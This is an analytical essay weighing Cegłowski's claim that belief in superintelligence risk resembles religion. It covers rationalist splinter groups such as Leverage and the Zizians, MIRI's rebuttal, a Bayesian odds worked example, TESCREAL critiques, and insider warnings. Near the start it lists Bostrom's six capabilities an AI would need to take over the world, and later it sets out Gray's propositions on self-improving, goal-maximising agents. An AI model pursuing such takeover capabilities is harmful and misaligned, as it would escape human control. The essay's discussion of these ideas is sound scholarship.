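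Cegłowski considers AI cosplay, in which believers imitate the godlike mind they imagine, the most harmful effect of all. Bostrom's book lists six things an AI would have to master to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. To Cegłowski, believers in Silicon Valley seem to be working through the same "quasi-sociopathic checklist". Altman is his main example, because of Altman's interest in remaking cities, secret political work and concern with personal productivity. Cegłowski compares such people to nine-year-olds in a tent who frighten themselves with the shadows they cast by flashlight, because the mind they imagine resembles their own. He predicts that voters will eventually turn against them, and he recommends better science fiction, especially Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers,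 who had lived under totalitarian governments and knew the limits of utopian thinking.

The tent is a good image, and it may explain why ambitious people picture an ambitious machine. The checklist is much weaker, because most large technology companies work on strategy, research and productivity whatever their owners think of AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who in 2017 called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible, ran a company that fits the list at least as well as Altman's did. Cegłowski didn't use a better example of people trying to get there first. In December 2015, Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI, partly because they feared what others might build.

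Of these examples, only the anecdote about Non Player Characters concerns rationalists. Ito's remark was about students, and the rest are about investors and executives. Software controls a Non Player Character in a video game, so calling someone this implies that he has no mind of his own. Cegłowski is right to call it "a horrible way to look at the world".

Cegłowski's contrast between Silicon Valley's wealth and the poverty around it is also about the industry. California did have the highest poverty rate of any state by the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which accounts for housing costs, though not by the official one. But rich industries unconnected to superintelligence also neglect their poor neighbours. Cory Doctorow, recommending the talk on Boing Boing, went further than Cegłowski, saying that the richest 1% use the story of AI to make inequality seem natural and even beneficial.

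### Rationalist groups that went wrong

Much better evidence about rationalist life comes from Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups for the article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* in the magazine Asterisk (2025). Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless, in a community that is otherwise "remarkably functional".

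One of the harmful groups was Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers held very long sessions examining one another's minds. They began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass from person to person, and many came to think that the occult was real. Eventually, factions fought each other with rituals. Another group, Black Lotus, was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist, based a metaphysical system partly on a role-playing game.

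These groups were closer to religion than anything in Cegłowski's talk. They had the shared practices that Durkheim's definition requires, a belief in hidden forces and, at Leverage, rituals. But their strangest beliefs had nothing to do with superintelligence.

AI mattered mainly because it raised the stakes. According to Brennan, Yudkowsky implicitly promises in the essays that founded the community that you can learn to think better, fix your life and join a small elite that decides humanity's future. That promise attracts people who want an authority to perfect them and give them a part in the plan. Many of those who ended up in bad groups were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for a place to sleep in the Bay Area. If you think AI is about to kill everyone and you lack the skills to help, you may attach yourself to anyone who claims to have a project. Inside the group, even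 a petty argument over food can seem enormously important.

Cegłowski had warned about much of this. "Grandiosity" was one of his headings, and he distrusted people who reach "preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning". Brennan also tells readers to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it gets, particularly if it concludes that nothing else matters. But Cegłowski feared what rich men might do to everybody else, whereas the people in Brennan's article mostly had little money or power and mostly hurt each other.

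The same belief could also do people good. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and out of work when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got himself up in the morning by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health. Brennan thinks groups like his stay healthy because they do things that can visibly succeed or fail, while the bad groups cut themselves off and talk about their own feelings for ten hours at a time. Even within Leverage, teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to do better. Most of Brennan's interviewees still insisted that the beliefs were the core problem and that isolation made it worse.

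Brennan's ten interviews can't settle this question. Brennan knew several of the interviewees personally, and doesn't estimate how many rationalists there are or how often other subcultures produce such groups. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional".

### The Zizians

The most notorious of Brennan's groups is a loose set of vegan anarchist transhumanists whom outsiders call Zizians, after the blogger Jack "Ziz" LaSota. Fortune (2026) lists six deaths since 2022 that police and reporters have linked to them. One member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and the landlord was later killed. Another member's parents were shot dead in Pennsylvania. A border agent and another member died in a shoot-out in Vermont in January 2025.

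Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from accusations. Early in 2026, seven members were in jail in three states, awaiting trial, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The Star Tribune then reported that one of them had left jail on $15,000 bail. He, LaSota and a third member faced Maryland charges over guns, LSD and trespassing, but not over any killing. In November, LaSota was preparing to represent herself in a federal gun case, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026).

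Two others face far more serious accusations. Prosecutors accuse Teresa Youngblut of killing the border agent, and she could face the death penalty if convicted. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that by September her case had gone more than a year without a hearing. Her lawyers dispute the official account of the shooting, as Keays had reported earlier in *‘Substantial concerns’* (2026), and the Vermont newspaper Seven Days noted that the authorities had said little about who fired the fatal shots. Maximilian Snyder is accused of stabbing the landlord, who was due to testify against other Zizians.

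Brennan treats the members' part in the violence as settled and blames a version of decision theory under which they should always escalate when threatened. This is distantly related to the answer to the basilisk, that you should never give in to blackmail. But refusing to give in to a blackmailer is very different from attacking him, and Yudkowsky has said he does not look for ways to threaten blackmailers in return. Brennan's evidence is that the Zizians argued for their theory for years before the violence, and that Snyder seems to have known LaSota mainly through her blog. Brennan admits this explanation is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask.

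Even if Brennan is right, it would be unfair to judge the thousands of people who read LessWrong or go to rationalist meetings by a handful who broke away from them. Seven Days calls the Zizians a "fringe offshoot", and the newsletter The Ruffian says most rationalists are appalled by them, though its writer agrees with Brennan that the case is not a complete anomaly. The group also combined its ideas about AI with radical views on animal rights and gender, so its history is weak evidence of what fear of AI alone does to people.

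Brennan wants rationalists to talk more about "ethical injunctions", which are things, such as murder, that you should not do even when you have a really good argument for them. Cegłowski's householder, who shuts the door on visitors whose arguments he cannot refute, follows a similar rule about what to believe.

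## How have rationalists answered, and how good are the answers?

Matthew Gray wrote the fullest answer to Cegłowski, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, in January 2017, less than three months after the talk. Gray counted 22 arguments in the talk, 11 about the technology and 11 about the believers, and replied briefly to each. His main reply to the arguments about the believers was that you learn whether AI is dangerous by studying AI, however odd the people who fear it may be.

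### The Wright brothers and the clown

Gray agreed that most millenarians have been wrong and that many have hurt themselves. But he doubted that we can learn much about machines from a history of human error. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason lost. Gray also cited Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whose high-yield wheat is often credited with saving a billion lives. If Borlaug had predicted this, anyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, because almost nobody in history could truthfully have made that prediction.

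Gray's rule is that a good objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. You can mock a clown as easily for saying that 2+2=4 as for saying that 2+2=5, but you can show that he has contradicted himself only if he says 5. Gray thought outside-view arguments were like the mockery, "too easy to level against correct atypical views". When experiments are easy to run, being wrong about the first success of every kind does little harm, because somebody will soon prove you wrong, but the harm would be too great if the mistake led to human extinction.

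This is a good argument against relying on the outside view alone. But we remember the Wrights and Borlaug because they succeeded, and someone who bet against every flying machine before 1903 would have won nearly every time. The Wrights and Borlaug could also show doubters an aeroplane and fields of wheat, while nobody in 2017 could show anyone a superintelligence. A frightening claim deserves careful examination because being wrong about it could do great harm, but that doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

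Gray replied in a similar way to the charge that AI risk is a religion. He wrote that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, "but medical science can actually do ...", and that telling them apart requires looking at the arguments and results. He is right that a resemblance can't settle the matter. But medicine earned its reputation through results, and in 2017 the study of AI risk had produced mostly arguments. Gray admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem".

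### Szilárd's temperament

Gray had less to say about how believers behave. He agreed with Cegłowski's complaint about AI cosplay, that it is dangerous to treat people as pawns or to act unethically for a greater good. But he doubted that people working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what we want, were worse about this than other programmers or engineers. In any case, he said, you wouldn't set the budget for nuclear security by how much you liked Leó Szilárd's temperament.

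Szilárd, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, was eccentric but right. He also helped write the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, which helped start the American bomb program. Altman and Musk's fear of AI played a similar part in the founding of OpenAI. Szilárd's example therefore helps show why a believer's character doesn't refute the belief, but it is poor evidence that the belief does no harm.

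Gray answered the charge of megalomania by saying that developers should give the first very capable systems modest goals, because those are easier to get right. As for hero complexes, he wanted many more researchers to work on the problem and didn't care who got the credit. He hoped that "in ten years it will just feel like normal research". Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, remembers the mood of 2016 and 2017 differently. In a conversation that Davis recorded in 2025, she said people then talked of modifying their minds for a special mission to save the world. She also said that one of the movement's leaders (she wasn't sure which) had told her humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally. This is one person's memory, but she is describing what Cegłowski was worried about, at about the time Gray was writing.

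Some of Cegłowski's other points were easier to answer. Gray agreed that it would be surprising to live at a turning point in history, but said there have been turning points before, such as the invention of agriculture, and enough evidence could persuade us that this is another. He also pointed out that you can worry about AI without believing in nanotechnology or galactic empires, and he found the idea that we live in a simulation "deeply questionable". He couldn't see why believing in superintelligence should make anyone want more of other people's data. That was fair for MIRI, which mostly did mathematics, but less so for companies that train their models on data.

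### What would change Gray's mind

Gray also said what would make him "much more sympathetic" to Cegłowski. He would have to stop believing any one of these five propositions:

1. A system can grow more powerful without growing more benevolent.
2. Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
3. Computational ability helps a system to improve itself, and the resulting feedback loop could double its abilities in a time closer to weeks than to years.
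4. Companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that try to maximise whatever goal they receive.
5. Human empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the brain, so it would be easier to build a general problem solver without empathy than with it.

People in a cult don't usually publish a list of what would weaken their faith, so the list is some evidence against the comparison. It also shows why the two men talked past each other, since all five propositions are about machines or the companies that build them, and nothing Cegłowski said about believers could have changed Gray's mind. The third is the easiest to test by observation, because people can measure how fast AI systems improve. The fifth looks weaker than it did in 2017, because companies now train general problem solvers on human writing. These systems imitate empathy easily, though that doesn't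 mean they have it.

### How much should the robes count?

Gray wrote that appearances are "genuinely useful, but only to a point", and that a good argument "screens off" what you knew about the person making it. This means that once you know how strong the argument is, you learn nothing more from the speaker's appearance about whether the conclusion is true.

Some made-up numbers show what is at stake. Suppose you start by giving a claim about the end of the world a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then notice that the people who make it seem religious, and you think such features are half as common among true claims as among false ones. You therefore halve the odds:

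$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{18}$$

The claim now has 1 chance in 19, or about 5%. Next you study the evidence and decide that it is ten times likelier to exist if the claim is true. If the religious features still count, you multiply the new odds by ten:

$$\frac{1}{18} \times 10 = \frac{10}{18}$$

This gives 10 chances in 28, or about 36%. But if the religious features add no information once you have the evidence, you should skip the halving and multiply the original odds of 1 to 9 by ten, which gives 10 to 9, or about 53%. Gray would choose the higher figure, or something close to it, while Cegłowski thinks the religious features still matter after you have heard the arguments.

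Cegłowski's best rejoinder is that you have probably misjudged the evidence. You can judge an argument only by how strong it seems to you, and he thought clever people were especially easy to impress. Suppose you would be this impressed by the case for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Being impressed should then multiply the odds by three instead of ten, which lowers the two answers to about 14% and 25%. The robes are also still somewhat informative, because they suggest that the visitors belong to a group with a lot of practice at being convincing.

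So screening off works only as far as you can check the argument. Yudkowsky said much the same in "Argument Screens Off Authority", the 2007 essay Gray's phrase comes from. He admitted there that in practice nobody can do without authority completely. A machine-learning researcher can check more of the argument for AI risk than Cegłowski could check of what he heard on Art Bell's show, and so should give less weight to how the believers look.

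People who can't check an argument themselves can ask who has checked it. Gray listed ten respected researchers, including Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, as evidence that the appearances "look pretty good". The list shows that serious people took the subject seriously, though not that all ten expected a catastrophe. It is still a problem for Cegłowski, because his householder sees only robes and beads and would have found a Berkeley computer scientist harder to turn away.

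### Admitting the resemblance

Rationalists had worried about becoming a cult long before Cegłowski's talk. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" (2007), Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless it keeps working against the drift, just as a house stays cool only while the air conditioner is running. If he was right, cultish behaviour is weak evidence about whether a group's cause is good. But Yudkowsky's own followers would also have to keep working against the drift, and Taylor's memories suggest that they sometimes failed.

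Scott Alexander answered the general charge in "Is Everything A Religion?" (2015). People had applied the label to so many movements, he observed, that it seemed to fit almost any group that cared about something. In terms of the example above, he was saying that religious features are about as common among true beliefs as among false ones, so that you shouldn't halve the odds at all. This works less well for the promise of immortality, the strongest item on Cegłowski's list. (Cegłowski's talk was still drawing replies in 2024, when Liron Shapira gave it an episode of his podcast, Doom Debates.)

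Other members of these movements think the resemblance deserves some weight. In *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies argues that anyone who predicts the end of the world must show how the prediction differs from all the failed ones, and why the difference makes it more credible. The student thought climate scientists could do this, since all 17 of the older climate models in one assessment had correctly projected warming and ten had got the rate about right. But AI researchers had a record of broken promises, including a Japanese project that cost $850 million and ended "with a whimper" in 1992. The student concludes that the philosopher Toby Ord was not justified in putting the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at 10% from AI and 0.1% from climate change.

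This is a better use of the outside view than Cegłowski's, because it compares the records of actual forecasters. But those AI researchers had promised machines that worked, and their failure to build them is little evidence of whether a working machine would be safe. AI has also advanced so quickly since then that those failures are now a poor guide to the technology.

A commenter on another forum post, *The AI Messiah*, was less cautious, arguing that people working on AI risk were "clearly better than most millenarians" at reasoning and that insiders could see this for themselves. The commenter dismissed concern about how things looked to outsiders as "modest epistemology", the view that you shouldn't trust your own reasoning over other people's. Careful reasoning is a real advantage if a group has it, but most millenarians probably felt that they were reasoning well too.

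In *If you had faith in humanity, would you still pray, to a machine god* (2026), the LessWrong user don't_wanna_be_stupid_any_more suggests that people might also want a machine god because they have despaired of each other. Cegłowski overlooked this motive and explained the appeal mainly by the wish to live forever. The author grew up in Libya during two civil wars and, as a teenager, believed that only an "apocalyptic cataclysm" could give the country a fresh start. Later the author met people online who felt the same way about the whole human race.

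### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the ethics of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, later extended the charge to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and longtermists think our effect on the distant future is among the most important considerations in ethics. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports Torres's view that the "doomers" who fear AI and the "accelerationists" who want it developed faster belong to the same faith and are fighting a "clash of eschatologies".

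Cegłowski also put Kurzweil and Bostrom in one group, but never offered a theory of seven movements. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that such people share assumptions that outsiders may miss. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. But both believe AI will determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in voting.

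Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become a posthuman. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* points to a bigger difference: some accelerationists seem to welcome a future without humans, while people who work on AI safety want to prevent one. That difference in aims matters more than the story both sides may well have inherited.

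Torres also fears that people who expect paradise will sacrifice the living to reach it. Brennan replies that the disagreement is really about facts. If you think AI may kill everyone within 30 years, you will worry about it whether or not you care about trillions of future people. This is a strong reply, but Brennan is less reassuring about how rationalists and effective altruists might act. Brennan says moral philosophers mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom, whereas these groups act on some of them, "and there, of course, comes the danger". They talk about "getting off the crazy train" before an argument leads them to do something terrible, but Brennan admits that nobody has a principled way to decide when to do so.

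### Metz and Davis

Cegłowski had said little about what believers do together. Cade Metz reported on this in *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025), which describes Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley with stained-glass windows that serves as the rationalists' unofficial headquarters. People meet there every Tuesday to discuss the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays. Each December, hundreds of people in the Bay Area celebrate the winter solstice with songs and stories. At a recent celebration, Brennan, the master of ceremonies, warned the audience that if humanity failed, every child would die and so would everyone else. A Franciscan theologian told Metz that "religion is text and story and ritual," and she thought the rationalists had all three.

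That is better evidence of a religious community than anything in Cegłowski's talk. But Metz also called the rationalists' concerns "near-religious", and in an audio commentary he described the claim that AI would soon match the human brain as "an argument based on faith". Eight days later, Zack Davis, a rationalist who has also criticized the community in writing, interviewed him about this and published the exchange under the name ZMD as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Davis told him that an uncertain argument is different from a leap of faith, and cited METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found that AI slowed programmers down. Davis said this reply would have been fine in the article because, unlike the word "faith", it was an argument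 about evidence.

Davis was right about that. He also asked how Hinton fitted the story, since Hinton had put the danger above 50% and clearly hadn't got the idea from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz answered that many of Hinton's students disagree with him. That shows experts are divided, but not that either side is religious.

On 20 August, Davis sent Metz a letter asking why Yudkowsky had founded a movement and Kurzweil had not, though Kurzweil's promises of immortality are much more like a religion. Davis thought Yudkowsky had succeeded because people who already knew some science found his essays about reasoning credible. He admitted that at 17 he had written in his diary that dreams of a technological paradise were "a lot like religious stories of salvation", only more plausible. He now considered this a layman's mistaken first reaction. But Brennan noted that Yudkowsky's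 essays also promise readers a part in deciding humanity's future. People may want that from a religion as much as they want immortality.

Metz wrote back that Davis had explained his position well and that other people's positions deserved space too. When they met again in October, with Taylor and others, Metz asked where the analogy failed. Taylor compared rationalists with Mormons, who also have beliefs about space and the future of humanity, and said the difference was that rationalists would defend theirs from generally accepted scientific premises. Davis agreed that "psychologically and sociologically you can compare it to a religion", and that arguing over what the Sequences really mean was like religion. But he said anyone can read them and check whether they appeal to reasoning and experiments or to divine revelation.

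He went further than most critics by calling the movement a "doomsday cult", but added that "doomsday is still real". He feared Metz would print only the first half. Both halves could well be true. Still, a willingness to argue proves less than Taylor suggested, because Cegłowski's visitors will also answer questions for as long as you like.

### When the warning comes from inside

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed, but that competition kept them building.

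Critics quickly applied the old comparison with religion. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, traces the rationalists' "salvation stories" and says their history matters now that former members want the public to trust them about AI. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, introduces a conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who sees some truth in the phrase "the rapture of the nerds". Kelly, who is religious himself, found it "kind of silly" that people expect AI either to make us immortal or to kill us all, with nothing in between. Gilman draws on the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused modern political movements of trying to bring about the end of history in this world by their own efforts. Gilman thinks AI companies have a "small caste of initiates" who believe they are about to deliver the last judgment.

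Kelly's complaint doesn't fit Hubinger very well, since someone who puts the chance of extinction somewhat above 10% thinks other outcomes are more likely. Gilman's description fits the executives better. They say the technology is dangerous and that it is safest in their own hands, which is close to what Cegłowski called megalomania. But Gilman also gives an ordinary explanation, that each company fears a less careful rival will win if it stops. Generals in an arms race reason the same way for reasons that aren't religious. Rebecca Solnit uses religious language while taking the alarm seriously. The subtitle of *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) sets "the worshippers of machines" against human beings, but she calls Coxon's warning a fire alarm.

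The comparison fits Coxon worst of all. He gave up his job to warn people about something he had been helping to build, and he had seen how the companies train their models. Cegłowski's visitors knew about the UFO only from each other. Company staff still aren't neutral witnesses. Anthropic has long attracted people who were already worried about AI, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers chosen at random. Training a model also teaches people more about how fast it is improving than about whether a much more capable one would kill everybody. Hubinger's 10% is a judgement, and nobody has a way to measure the risk.
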